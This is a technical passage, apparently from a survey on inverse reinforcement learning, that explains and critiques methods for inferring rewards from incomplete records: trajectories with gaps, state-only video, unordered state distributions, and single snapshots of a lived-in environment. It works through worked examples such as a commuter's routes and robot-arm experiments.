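The reward also applies only to whole games. During training, the agent learns which actions tend to lead to metrics like the players', but this doesn't show which actions or situations the players valued. Two games with the same seven metrics receive the same reward even if one was a win and the other a loss. The players presumably wanted to win, but that goal influences f only through its effect on the metrics. Adding the game's result as an eighth metric would fix this omission, but a researcher would have to know already that winning matters.

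AILAD also returns a single f and, unlike a Bayesian method, does not indicate how many other rewards would explain the players' behaviour equally well.

The researchers did not test whether their method could recover a known reward from an artificial player. They justify this by citing *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, in which Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents and found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. That is a good reason to test imitation on people, but a person's true reward is unknown, so testing whether a method recovers the reward requires an artificial player. The experiment therefore supports AILAD as a way to imitate metrics but does not test whether it can infer rewards.

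Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues concede that they can offer few guarantees that the agent's overall behaviour matches the players'. GAIL had such a guarantee in principle because state-action frequencies determine a policy, but many policies can produce the same metrics. The researchers argue that for play-testing the metrics sometimes matter more than the behaviour behind them. In the CARMI study, they had warned that relying on metrics becomes riskier in long games, where an agent could gather the expected amount of resources in an unexpected way and mislead the designers.

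### Variety without individual players

The agent's random input z helps it produce varied games, but the reward doesn't require the agent to use it. The discriminator receives the metrics without z, so an agent that ignored z would get the same reward if it could match the players' distribution some other way. Removing z modestly increased the average distances, which suggests that the trained agent did use it, but the version without z still had lower distances than CARMI.

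The reward also gives the agent only a weak incentive to learn rare styles. If 10% of players have a cautious style and the agent never uses it but matches everyone else perfectly, its average reward is −0.11, close to the maximum of zero. If 10% of its games instead end in results that players produce only 0.1% of the time, its average reward is −0.37. Finn and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of adversarial training, which favours realistic examples at the expense of diversity.

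Even when the agent uses z, a given value need not correspond to any one player or group. The same value might produce aggressive play on one level and cautious play on the next, as long as the overall mixture of styles resembled the players'. AILAD's single f covers the whole pool of players, whereas mixture models of experts try to assign separate rewards. Each of the 25 people played eight training levels, so the researchers could have checked whether individuals kept the same style from level to level. The discriminator could not learn this, because it received each set of metrics separately and without a player label.

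## What can be done when parts of a trajectory are missing?

A trajectory with gaps contains more information than end-of-game metrics, because it still records many of the expert's individual choices in order. But the gaps can distort the estimated reward, and the size of the distortion depends on why the data are missing.

Suppose a GPS tracker records Alice's commutes from her old house. She first chooses between the motorway and the city. If she picks the city, she then chooses between the park and the street at a junction. As before, she takes the motorway on 50% of trips and the park and the street on 25% each, and her true weights are w = 0 for scenery and c = 0.069 for each minute on the road. The tracker sometimes loses its signal at the junction and recovers it only at work. The log then shows that she drove through the city, but not whether she took the park or the street.

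### Ignoring the gaps

The simplest approach is to drop every trip that has a gap. A less wasteful one is to keep whatever was recorded, which is her first choice on every trip and her choice at the junction when the signal wasn't lost. The table compares the two approaches for two faults, each of which leaves a gap in 25% of trips.

| | Signal fails on half of all city trips | Signal fails on 80% of park trips and 20% of street trips |
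|---|---|---|
| Trips logged as park, street, motorway | 12.5%, 12.5%, 50% | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| Estimate after dropping trips with gaps | w = 0, c = 0.139 | w = −1.39, c = 0.092 |
| Estimate from the visible pieces | w = 0, c = 0.069 | w = −1.39, c = 0.022 |

With the first fault, dropping incomplete trips removes half of the city trips but no motorway trips, so Alice appears to care twice as much about time as she really does. Using the visible pieces instead gives the right answer, because the failures have nothing to do with which road she takes from the junction.

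The second fault could arise if trees in the park block the signal. The tracker then misses most of the park trips, and both estimates imply that Alice dislikes scenery when she is indifferent to it. A longer log would not help, because the error in w is the logarithm of 0.2/0.8, the ratio of the chances that the signal gets through on each road, which doesn't depend on how often she drives. The visible pieces also give too low a value for c. If she disliked the park, the city would offer her only one good road, so an even split between motorway and city would suggest that she barely minds a longer drive.

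Robots that learn by watching often miss parts of a trajectory. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that must slip past patrolling robots. It watches them from a fixed position and can see them perfectly in one area but not at all elsewhere, which researchers call occlusion. An early method by Bogert and Doshi (2014) leaves the hidden places out of both the expert's feature totals and the model's, so that the two totals cover the same places. But if a feature occurs only in hidden places, both totals are zero and the method reveals nothing about that feature's weight.

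### Filling the gaps

In 2016, Bogert, Doshi and co-authors introduced a method called HiddenDataEM, which estimates what happened in the gaps. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for incomplete data. Arora and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Start with random reward weights θ.
2. Give each possible completion of each path its probability under the current weights.
3. Use these probabilities to average the feature totals of the completed paths.
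4. Fit new weights by maximum entropy IRL, as if these averages were the expert's own.
5. Return to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

The average in step 3 is

φ̂ = (1/N) Σ_Y Σ_Z P(Z | Y, θ) φ(Y, Z)

where N is the number of paths, Y is the visible part of a path, Z is one way to complete it, and φ(Y, Z) is the feature total of the completed path.

Suppose the tracker has the first fault and the learner starts at w = 2. The learner assigns 88% of the gaps to the park and refits, which gives w = 0.80. The next two rounds give 0.39 and 0.19, and the estimate converges to the true value of zero. The error roughly halves each round because half of the junction choices are missing. If the tracker failed on every city trip, w would stay at 2, as it did when the observer had only durations.

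EM gives the same final answer here as using only the visible pieces, because both roads lead from the junction to work and the ends of the gap give no evidence of which one the driver took. Filling gaps is more useful when the ends make some routes more likely than others, for instance if the signal returns at a bridge that drivers rarely reach by the street.

EM can converge to different weights depending on where it starts, so researchers run it from several random starting points and keep the solution with the highest entropy.

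The patrol-watching robot also has to learn while data are still arriving. Arora and colleagues process the paths in batches and keep a running average of the filled-in feature totals. In simulations, this version learned about as well as the original in much less time. However, it does not refill old gaps when the weights improve, so poor early guesses remain in the average.

Sensors can also pick up signals from things other than the expert. Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, extend EM to infer each signal's source together with the expert's path. They tested this in a 5 × 5 grid where the learner received 40 signals per step, divided equally among the expert and the distracting objects. Given a fairly reliable guess at each signal's source, the learner did nearly as well as one that knew the true paths, even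 with 13 distracting objects, when only about three of the 40 signals came from the expert. A learner that attributed every signal to the expert made no errors without distracting objects, but its performance quickly worsened as their number grew.

Their model can even use reflections. If the expert's arm hides an onion from the camera, for example, the onion may still be visible in the chrome of a nearby machine. The learner can discover what such reflections indicate by updating its model of the sensor as it estimates the expert's path.

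### Adding up the completions

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, skip the filling step. They add up the probabilities of all the completions and look for the single most probable reward:

R* = argmax_R P(R) ∏_Y Σ_Z P(Y, Z | R)

"Marginal" refers to the sum over Z, and MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the most probable value given the data. The formula is the likelihood that Kangasrääsiö and Kaski use for summaries, multiplied by a prior.

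A sensor may also misread the steps it records. Suresh and Doshi account for this by multiplying the probability of each path by a factor O(o | s, a) for every recorded step. This factor is the probability that the sensor records o when the expert takes action a in state s, and the researcher has to know or measure it in advance.

Their first test was a simulation in which a drone watches a fugitive cross a 4 × 4 grid towards a safe sector. They hid 10–40% of the fugitive's steps. In some runs, when the fugitive reached the safe sector, the drone had a 30% chance of mistakenly placing them in a neighbouring one. They measured how much value an agent would lose by following the learned policy instead of the fugitive's. The loss was much lower for marginal MAP than for a version of HiddenDataEM that they had adapted for sensor noise, though HiddenDataEM was slightly faster.

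In the second test, a robot arm learned to sort onions by using 12 recordings of a person doing the job. People walking past the camera hid an average of four states per recording, and the vision software misidentified about 30% of the rest. The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy.

| | Marginal MAP | HiddenDataEM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 of 30 | 16 of 25 |
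| Good onions left on the conveyor | 18 of 20 | 15 of 25 |
| Share of binned onions that were blemished | 92% | 62% |

Marginal MAP sorted 41 onions correctly, compared with 31 for HiddenDataEM, and learned more than ten times faster in this larger problem. But the test used only one policy from each method, and the two batches contained different numbers of blemished onions. Some of the mistakes may also have come from the robot's camera during sorting rather than from what the robot had learned.

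Adding up the completions does not alone explain the improvement. EM stops where the summed likelihood is flat, so with the same model of the expert and no prior, the two methods would have the same candidate solutions. Unlike HiddenDataEM, Marginal MAP uses a prior, searches for the best weights differently, and assumes that the expert chooses actions by the ordinary Q. Suresh and Doshi changed all of these at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. Both tests also measured behaviour, which the robot could reproduce well even with the wrong reward.

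### Solving for all the gaps together

A long gap, like a summary, can be consistent with too many paths to list. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) calculate the sum over all these paths without listing them.

Let Q be a matrix whose entry Q(v, u) is the probability that the driver's next road is v when the current road is u. The matrix Q² then contains the probabilities for two steps, Q³ for three, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

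I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

The entry of this matrix for roads v and u is the sum of the probabilities of all paths from u to v. A gap between u and v multiplies the likelihood by this sum. In a network where drivers can circle back, the sum counts each return to v, so it is the expected number of visits to v, although Mai and colleagues call it the probability of reaching v.

A program doesn't have to calculate the whole inverse. It puts all the gaps from trips with the same destination into one system of linear equations:

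(I − Q)Π = D

Column k of D has a 1 in the row for the road where gap k begins. The answer for gap k is in column k of Π, in the row for the road where the gap ends. Each destination needs its own system because drivers' choices depend on where they are going.

With T features and G destinations, each update of the weights requires solving (T + 1)(1 + G) systems. For four features and 100 destinations, that is 505 systems, however many gaps the log has. More gaps only add columns to D, and the program can reuse the most computationally intensive part of the calculation for every column.

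Mai and colleagues also calculate the expert's policy by solving linear equations rather than by repeated approximation. On complete data, this reduced the time from 96 seconds to 1.5 and gave almost the same reward.

They tested the method on 1,832 taxi trips through a network of 7,288 road links. They removed a random stretch from the middle of each trip, learned a reward from the remainder, and measured how well it explained the complete trips. The methods showed no visible difference when the probability of removing a link was below 40%. At 90%, using the linear equations gave clearly better results than using only the visible pieces.

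When the gaps were long, EM did worse than ignoring them. To keep the computation manageable, Mai and colleagues gave EM only completions of up to five or eight steps and dropped any gap that these could not bridge. A driver who had taken a long way round therefore appeared to have taken a short cut. This result is evidence only against EM with a truncated list of completions, because EM would have the same likelihood to maximise if it could consider every path.

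The linear method can work on networks with loops, although Suresh and Doshi dismiss it as impractical because they say it requires a network without them. Mai and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for calculating the policy. Either the network has no loops, or the rewards for travel are negative enough that, at every road, the values of exp(reward) for the possible next roads add up to less than one. With three possible next roads, a reward of −1.1 for each would be enough.

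The sum over all path lengths ignores some useful information. A GPS log usually records when the signal disappeared and returned, which limits how far the car could have gone. If the observer knows that exactly n steps are missing, the correct factor is the corresponding entry of Qⁿ, which excludes paths of any other length.

### When one segment is enough

For continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm or a steering wheel, researchers usually call the problem inverse optimal control. They describe the expert as minimising a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. If the expert is exactly optimal, a short segment of the movement can be enough to recover the whole cost function.

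Suppose Alice's car is 10 units from the centre of its lane. At step k she moves it by u_k, which leaves it at distance x_k from the centre. She minimises the sum of ω₁x_k² + ω₂u_k² over all steps, where ω₁ is her dislike of being off-centre and ω₂ is her dislike of steering. She could move slightly further at step k and correspondingly less at the next step, which would change x_k but no later position. On an optimal path, a tiny change of this kind cannot lower the cost, which implies

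ω₁x_k = ω₂(u_(k+1) − u_k)

Suppose she first moves by −6.18, which leaves her 3.82 from the centre, and then by −2.36. The difference between the moves is also 3.82, so the two weights must be equal. An observer can work this out from these two steps without seeing the rest of the drive. A single step is not enough, because a large correction could mean either that she minds being off-centre now or that staying off-centre would lead to larger penalties later.

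Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, generalise this calculation. For a segment of l steps starting at time t, they derive the equation

H(t, l) [ω; λ] = 0

where ω contains the r unknown weights and λ contains n numbers, one for each dimension of the state. These describe how small changes in the state at the end of the segment would affect later costs. H is the recovery matrix, which the observer can calculate from the visible states and actions, the dynamics and the list of features.

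Each step adds m rows to H, where m is the number of control inputs. The segment determines the weights, up to their overall scale, if the rank of H reaches r + n − 1. Reaching this rank takes at least (r + n − 1)/m steps, rounded up. In Alice's case, r = 2, n = 1 and m = 1, so the minimum is two steps.

The rank helps to show why the weights are uncertain. If two different sets of weights would make the whole path optimal, the rank stays below r + n − 1 however much of the path is visible. If the full path would reach the required rank but the visible segment does not, the weights are uncertain because part of the path is missing. The segment's content matters as well as its length. If Alice is already in the centre of the lane and driving straight, every x and u is zero, and watching her for another hour adds no information about the weights.

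Older methods that Jin and colleagues tested have no λ, so they don't account for what happens after the segment. In a simple linear system with true weights of 0.507, 0.845 and 0.169, these methods gave weights of 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 for some segments. The recovery matrix gave the right weights after about 20 steps from every starting point tested.

They also simulated a robot arm with two joints, for which the theoretical minimum is three steps. Noise in the observations made it necessary to use more:

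| Standard deviation of the noise | Average steps needed, out of 2,000 | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 65 | 0.18% |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.17% |
| 0.001 | 289 | 0.10% |

At the middle noise level, adding four irrelevant features raised the number of steps required from 101 to 414, though the method still gave these features weights close to zero. However, the researchers produced the data by adding noise to a simulated arm's exactly optimal path. Measurement noise may not resemble the ways a person's movements deviate from the optimum, so the tests don't show how well the method would handle those deviations.

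### Learning from a few waypoints

The recovery matrix needs consecutive steps, so it cannot use isolated points. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations*, teach a robot from a handful of positions that a person wants it to pass, each with a time but no action. They look for a cost function whose optimal path comes as close as possible to these waypoints:

minimise over p and η: Σ_i ‖y_i − g(ξ_p(η(τ_i)))‖²

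Here y_i is the waypoint for time τ_i, ξ_p is the optimal path for cost parameters p, g extracts the robot's position, and η converts the person's times into the robot's. The program finds the optimal path, calculates how adjusting p and η would change the errors, updates both and repeats.

The conversion η is there because a person may request a faster movement than the robot's motors can produce. Jin and colleagues assume that η starts at zero and always increases, so the waypoints are in the right order even if their times are wrong. In most of their tests they also assume that η(τ) = βτ, so all the times are wrong by the same factor.

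With this flexibility, if the robot moves slowly between two waypoints, the cause could be a high penalty on speed or just a large β. The waypoints therefore have to contain enough information to determine both the penalty and β.

In a test with a simulated arm, the learner had to recover four cost weights and β. The researchers fixed the weight on effort because the overall scale is otherwise undetermined. Each waypoint specifies two joint angles, so three waypoints provide six numbers for five unknowns. But the learner recovered the true values only with four or more waypoints. With three or fewer, it found other parameters whose path still fitted the waypoints. Having at least as many numbers as unknowns is therefore necessary but does not guarantee recovery.

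A wrong cost function may still be useful. From a new starting position, the arm ended within 0.006 units of the goal even when it had learned from a single waypoint, because the researchers had included the goal in the list of features. When they used a neural network that did not include the goal, the arm ended 1.375 units away after learning from five waypoints near the start of the movement, and 0.446 units away after learning from a different five, one of which was at the goal.

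The last test used a simulated drone that had to fly through two gates. The total squared error was 7.84 with five waypoints at roughly even intervals, and 8.35 when the researchers assigned random times to the waypoints but kept their order. They conclude that the choice of times has little influence on learning. But a single factor β cannot undo random changes to individual times, and both errors correspond to missing each waypoint by about 1.3 units. The comparison also measures only how well the paths fit, not whether the drone learned the same cost function in both cases.

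### Gaps that depend on the path

A learner can treat a gap as random if the probability of the gap is the same for every path that fits the visible record. This probability is then a constant factor in the likelihood and does not affect the estimated reward. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", although the gap may depend on anything the record shows. Alice's first fault meets the condition because the signal fails only in the city and the log shows when she is there. The second fault does not, because failure depends on which road she takes after the signal disappears.

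EM, marginal MAP and the linear equations do not correct the second fault automatically. If EM includes both roads but not the tracker's failure rates, it assigns 20% of the gaps to the park, because 20% of the visible junction choices are for the park, and it settles at w = −1.39 as before. In the linear method, the probability of getting from the junction to work is one for any weights, so the gap adds no information about them and the estimate is again −1.39. Marginal MAP has the same error, apart from the effect of its prior, because a missing reading contributes the same factor whichever road she took.

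To correct the error, the learner has to include the probability of the gap when it weighs the completions:

P(Z | Y, gap, θ) ∝ P(gap | Y, Z) P(Y, Z | θ)

With failure rates of 80% in the park and 20% on the street, EM then assigns four fifths of the gaps to the park when w = 0. Together with the visible trips, this gives the park and street equal shares, so the estimate stays at the true weights. A researcher could make the same correction in marginal MAP by treating "no signal" as one of the sensor's possible readings, and in the linear method by multiplying each hidden road's entries in Q by that road's chance of losing the signal.

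The correction is easiest for the robot watching the patrol, because its blind spots are known. A patrolling robot that disappears must be in one of those blind spots, so the learner should consider only completions that keep it out of view.

If the failure rates are unknown, the data may not determine the reward. Alice's log gives the frequencies of the three visible routes and of gaps. These four frequencies add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers, which is too few to determine her two weights and the two failure rates. The value of w could range from −2.20, if every gap were a street trip, to 0.41, if every gap were a park trip. Logging more commutes would not narrow this range, but measuring the failure rates with a few test drives along each road would. The uncertainty comes entirely from the gaps, because the complete log would identify both weights.

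The taxi experiment doesn't test this case, since Mai and colleagues removed stretches at random. The gaps in the onion recordings were probably close to random too, because they depended on when other people walked past the camera.

The recovery matrix is more robust because its equations hold for every segment of an exactly optimal path, whatever caused the gaps elsewhere. Some gaps can leave the matrix's rank too low, but they can't bias the weights as long as the expert is exactly optimal. If Alice sometimes oversteers and the tracker fails whenever she does, the visible segments will make her look like a more cautious driver than she is.

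Waypoints are a selected sample because a person chooses which positions to mark. If an exactly optimal path passes through all of them, this selection doesn't bias the fit, though it determines which weights the learner can recover. If no such path exists, the learned cost function depends on which parts of the route the person marked most densely.

An expert may also create gaps on purpose. If Alice switches off the tracker whenever she takes the park road because she doesn't want her employer to know, the failure rate depends on her preferences as well as her route. A learner could treat switching off the tracker as another action with its own reward. It would then have to infer how much she values privacy as well as scenery, and the log would record that she switched the tracker off but not what she wanted to hide.

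## What do states reveal without actions or order?

Even a record with no gaps can omit the expert's actions, as a film does. Photographs taken at random times also omit the order of the states, and a single photograph shows only one state.

### When a transition reveals the action

Two consecutive states identify the action if each action leads to a different next state, as when Alice turns at a junction. In other cases, the observer can only give each action a probability, using Bayes' theorem:

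P(a | s, s′) = T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_a′ T(s′ | s, a′) π(a′ | s)

In *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) use the term "inverse dynamics model" for the probability of an action given the states before and after it. Suppose that an expert moves between states A and B. When she is in A, she tries to leave 20% of the time, and half of those attempts fail. A film shows her reaching B on 10% of her steps from A and staying on the other 90%. Each time she stays, there is an 11% chance (10/90) that she tried to leave.

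Although the randomness hides individual actions in this example, an observer who knows the failure rate can still work out how often she chooses each one by doubling the 10%. In general, the film shows how often each state s′ follows state s, which equals Σ_a π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a). With enough film, these equations determine the policy as long as no action has the same effects as a weighted combination of the others.

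Actions with identical effects cause a more lasting problem. Yang and colleagues mention robot hands, where countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose. If two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂ always have the same effect, state-only recordings of a soft-optimal expert reveal only their combined probability, which depends on these rewards only through log(exp r₁ + exp r₂). Even unlimited recordings would therefore not show which action was effortless and which was exhausting.

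Some learners guess the missing actions and then clone them. They practise in the same environment, train a model to predict which action caused each transition, and use the model to label the film. Yang and colleagues object that the correct labels depend on the policy π, which the learner does not yet know. If a learner practises in A by choosing actions at random, a third of the steps on which it stays are failed attempts to leave. If it applied that fraction to the film, it would estimate that the expert tries to leave 40% of the time, twice the true rate. If the learner repeatedly practises with its new policy and relabels the film, the estimate falls to 33%, then 27%, and converges to 20%.

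Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, avoid guessing. Their method is a version of GAIL whose discriminator compares pairs of consecutive states instead of state-action pairs. The imitator tries to have the same effect on the environment as the expert, whatever actions this takes. Yang and colleagues prove how this objective relates to GAIL's:

mismatch in state-action pairs = mismatch in transitions + mismatch in the actions behind them

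Each mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The last term is zero if each transition has only one possible action. *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020) argues that it also approaches zero in robot tasks with deterministic dynamics or bounded randomness. In such tasks, a record of states alone is almost as useful to an imitator as one that includes actions. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) similarly finds that the recovered policy is unique if a reward on transitions is equivalent to a reward on actions.

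### Progress as a reward

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, learn a reward from video without recovering the actions. They train a network to look at two frames of an expert's video and predict the time between them:

d = (v − u) / (N − 1)

Here u and v are the frames' positions in the video and N is its length. The value is positive if the second frame comes later and negative if it comes earlier. When a robot practises the task, its reward for each step is the network's prediction for the frames before and after that step. The robot therefore gains reward for making progress and loses it for undoing progress.

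The training videos show only successes, so the network learns what failure looks like from pairs in reverse order. When Liu and colleagues trained it on forward pairs only, performance fell sharply on two tasks in which robots often fail to grasp an object.

The researchers tested the method on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 100 videos of each task. It had the highest success rate and learned fastest on nine of the ten, reaching nearly perfect success within 200,000 steps of practice. It also beat the simulator's hand-written reward on nine tasks. In another test on three tasks, the researchers provided one video of the robot and 20 of a person. Either source alone gave low success rates, but combining them gave much higher ones.

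The method assumes that a single frame shows how far the task has progressed. If a hand passes the same point on its way into a drawer and on its way out, the two frames look alike, although one is four steps from the end and the other is one step away. The network predicts the average, 2.5 steps, for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent frames at once, which would show the direction of movement.

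The method also assumes that the expert has a particular kind of reward. Liu and colleagues justify the method by considering an expert who loses one point per step until reaching the goal. The value of a state then depends only on the time remaining, and the reward for progress is a form of potential shaping. This reward helps the robot learn faster, but in the main tests the robot also received a separate signal when it succeeded. If Alice takes the park route for its scenery, the network will treat every minute of the detour as progress. A robot could learn her route from this reward, but we couldn't tell from the reward that she likes parks.

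### Where the expert spends time

Without order, the record becomes a distribution ρ_E(s), the share of time the expert spends in each state. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes that matching transitions assumes the imitator can make the same moves as the expert. Matching the state distribution does not need this assumption, so it could help a robot whose body differs from the expert's.

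The simplest approach treats the time an expert spends in a state as a sign of its value. *Density Matching Reward Learning* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2016) does this for state-action pairs. It chooses the reward with the highest average under the expert's distribution, subject to a limit on the reward's overall size. In the method's basic form, each pair's reward is proportional to how often the expert visits it. As with AILAD's reward, however, frequent visits don't necessarily show a preference. Alice may pass the same junction every morning only because it is on her way.

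Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, instead look for a reward under which a soft-optimal agent would spend its time as the expert does. They measure the mismatch with an f-divergence:

D(θ) = Σ_s ρ_θ(s) f(ρ_E(s) / ρ_θ(s))

where ρ_θ is the agent's distribution under the reward r_θ. The choice of the function f gives different measures. For example, f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ_θ from ρ_E, called the forward divergence.

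To improve the reward, the learner needs the gradient of D. Differentiating the formula gives

∇D = Σ_s h(ρ_E(s) / ρ_θ(s)) ∇ρ_θ(s), with h(u) = f(u) − u f′(u)

The remaining difficulty is ∇ρ_θ(s), the effect of a change in reward on the time spent in s. Raising the reward of one state makes every path through it more likely, which also increases visits to the other states on those paths. In the maximum entropy model, for paths of n steps, this effect is a covariance:

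∇ρ_θ(s) = (1 / λn) Cov(visits to s, Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t))

Substituting it into the previous equation gives

∇D = (1 / λn) Cov(Σ_t h(ρ_E(s_t) / ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t))

The covariance is over the agent's own paths, so the learner can estimate it from simulations. For the forward divergence, h(u) = −u, and each update raises the reward of states on paths through places the expert visits more often than the agent does.

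If we treat each of Alice's three routes as a single state, an agent with no preferences takes each route on a third of its trips, while Alice takes the motorway on half of hers. With λ = 1 and a step size of one, the update raises the motorway's reward by 0.17 and lowers the other two by 0.08 each. As in ordinary maximum entropy IRL, each change equals Alice's share of trips on that route minus the agent's.

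The full algorithm alternates between the agent and the reward:

1. Train a soft-optimal agent on the current reward.
2. Record the states on its paths.
3. Estimate the ratio ρ_E/ρ_θ, either from fitted densities or by training a discriminator D and computing D/(1 − D).
4. Update the reward with the gradient, and return to step 1.

In one test, Ni and colleagues specified an expert who spends equal time everywhere in a square room. A reward proportional to time spent would be the same everywhere, but their method gave higher rewards to places further from the agent's starting corner, because an agent needs more incentive to reach them.

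They also tested the method on simulated robots. The table shows the scores of agents that learned from one expert trajectory, as a share of the expert's score.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, forward divergence | 93% | 90% | 94% | 82% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 93% | 88% | 95% | 54% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 16 trajectories, the gap on the ant shrank to three percentage points (84% against 81%). New agents trained from scratch on the learned rewards reached 82–102% of the expert's score. In the AIRL paper's test with two disabled legs, agents trained on the rewards from f-IRL and maximum entropy IRL scored 141 and 146, slightly more than with AIRL's reward but less than half the score with the true reward.

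These tests used more information than an unordered distribution of states. The exact gradient is little help when the agent behaves very differently from the expert, so Ni and colleagues mixed the expert's trajectories into the covariance. This requires knowing which states came from the same episode, though not their order.

Maximum entropy IRL did about as well on three of the four robots, which is unsurprising because it too needs only the average visits to each state when outcomes are certain and the reward depends only on the state. Ni and colleagues argue, using a theorem from the AIRL paper, that their method can recover a state-only reward up to a constant. This result is much less useful if the expert cares about how she moves between states.

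### Clockwise or anticlockwise

Suppose two buses circle a loop road with stops at the north, east, south and west. One runs clockwise to take passengers from the northern stop to the market at the eastern one, and the other runs anticlockwise to take them home. Both buses spend a quarter of their time at each stop, so their state distributions are identical, but two consecutive photographs would be enough to tell them apart.

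An agent with no preferences, that starts at a random stop and picks a random direction each time, has the same state distribution as the clockwise bus. f-IRL would therefore terminate immediately with a reward of zero everywhere. No other state-only reward would explain the bus either, because its driver would have to prefer being in the east to being in the west when at the northern stop, and the reverse when at the southern stop.

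Torabi and colleagues warn that matching state distributions can fail in cyclic tasks. Including the direction of travel in the state solves this problem. For example, the simulated cheetah's state includes the speed of its joints, so a single state can reveal which way it is running.

More recently, *Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2026) reduced the data that distribution matching needs. Its method can use state-action pairs, pairs of states or single states, and the paper reports strong results on difficult control tasks with as few as 20 transitions. But a more efficient method still cannot distinguish the buses if the record contains only their positions.

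### One snapshot of a lived-in home

A single state can still be informative if the expert has had time to change it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that enters a home where someone has been living. If a fragile vase in a busy part of the room is still intact, the occupant has probably been walking around it.

Their likelihood adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the observed state s₀:

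p(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(s_(−H)) ∏_t π_t(a_t | s_t, θ) T(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

H is the number of steps the person has taken. The product runs from t = −H to −1, and the sum covers every sequence of earlier states and actions that ends in s₀. The formula is Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's likelihood with a summary function that keeps only the last state.

Suppose walking around the vase costs Alice one unit of effort, and she treats each crossing of the room as a separate choice. If she doesn't care about the vase, she walks around it 27% of the time. If breaking it would cost her three units, she walks around it 88% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and finds the vase intact after one crossing should assign 77% probability to the reward that penalises breaking it. After three crossings, this rises to 97%. If she never had a reason to go near the vase, it would be intact under both rewards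 and the odds would stay even.

To find the most likely reward weights, the learner averages the usual IRL gradient over the possible pasts. Each past counts in proportion to its probability given the observed data and the current reward weights, as each way of filling a gap does in EM. In small grid worlds, dynamic programming computes this average exactly.

Shah and colleagues tested whether the inferred reward could correct incomplete instructions. They added it to a specified reward that left out something Alice wanted, and compared the resulting robot with three others. One followed only the specified reward. The other two followed it too, but one also avoided changing any feature of the room, and the other avoided making states unreachable.

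| Test | Specified reward only | Avoid changes | Keep states reachable | Infer from snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Same, with a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, given only a part-filled basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train running when instructions omit it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
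| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided changes broke the train to stop it moving. In the fourth test, the snapshot showed a running train and one battery fewer than at the start. The learner inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences explain the missing battery almost equally well. The robot still behaved correctly.

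### Simulating the past backwards

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) samples possible pasts, because listing them all is impossible in a complex environment. Its method, Deep RLSP, simulates ordinary behaviour, then trains one network to predict the action that led to a state and another to predict the state before that action. Alternating between the two networks produces a possible past, one step at a time.

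The learner then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using the policy for its current reward. The gradient is approximately

average features of the backward paths − average features of the forward paths

For example, if the current reward favours breaking vases, the forward paths end with a broken vase, while every backward path starts from the observed state, where the vase is intact. The update therefore raises the reward for intact vases.

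A single state contains too little information to determine which features matter. A flexible network could reward only that exact state. Lindner and colleagues therefore learn the features separately, mostly from random behaviour, and use the single state only to set their weights.

They tested the method on simulated robots, using one state from an agent trained on the true reward. The table compares it with GAIL, which also received an action and the next state, and with a much simpler method that rewards similarity to the observed state and ignores the past.

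| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | Similarity to the snapshot | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The simple method did better on three of the four tasks, so reconstructing the past was unnecessary there. The cheetah's speed is part of its state, so an agent that keeps that state similar will keep running. For the pendulum, the researchers had to add examples of expert balancing to the training data, because a randomly controlled pendulum falls almost at once.

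Other tests give better evidence that simulating the past helps. In Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, with hand-written features, Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour wherever the exact method did, while the simple method failed in several. Deep RLSP also learned to balance the cheetah on one leg from a single state, though the cheetah sometimes fell. Learning to jump took 50 states, perhaps because one state in mid-air gives little information about the rest of the jump. Lindner and colleagues judged these two skills by watching videos because their numerical comparison was inconclusive.

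### What the observer has to know

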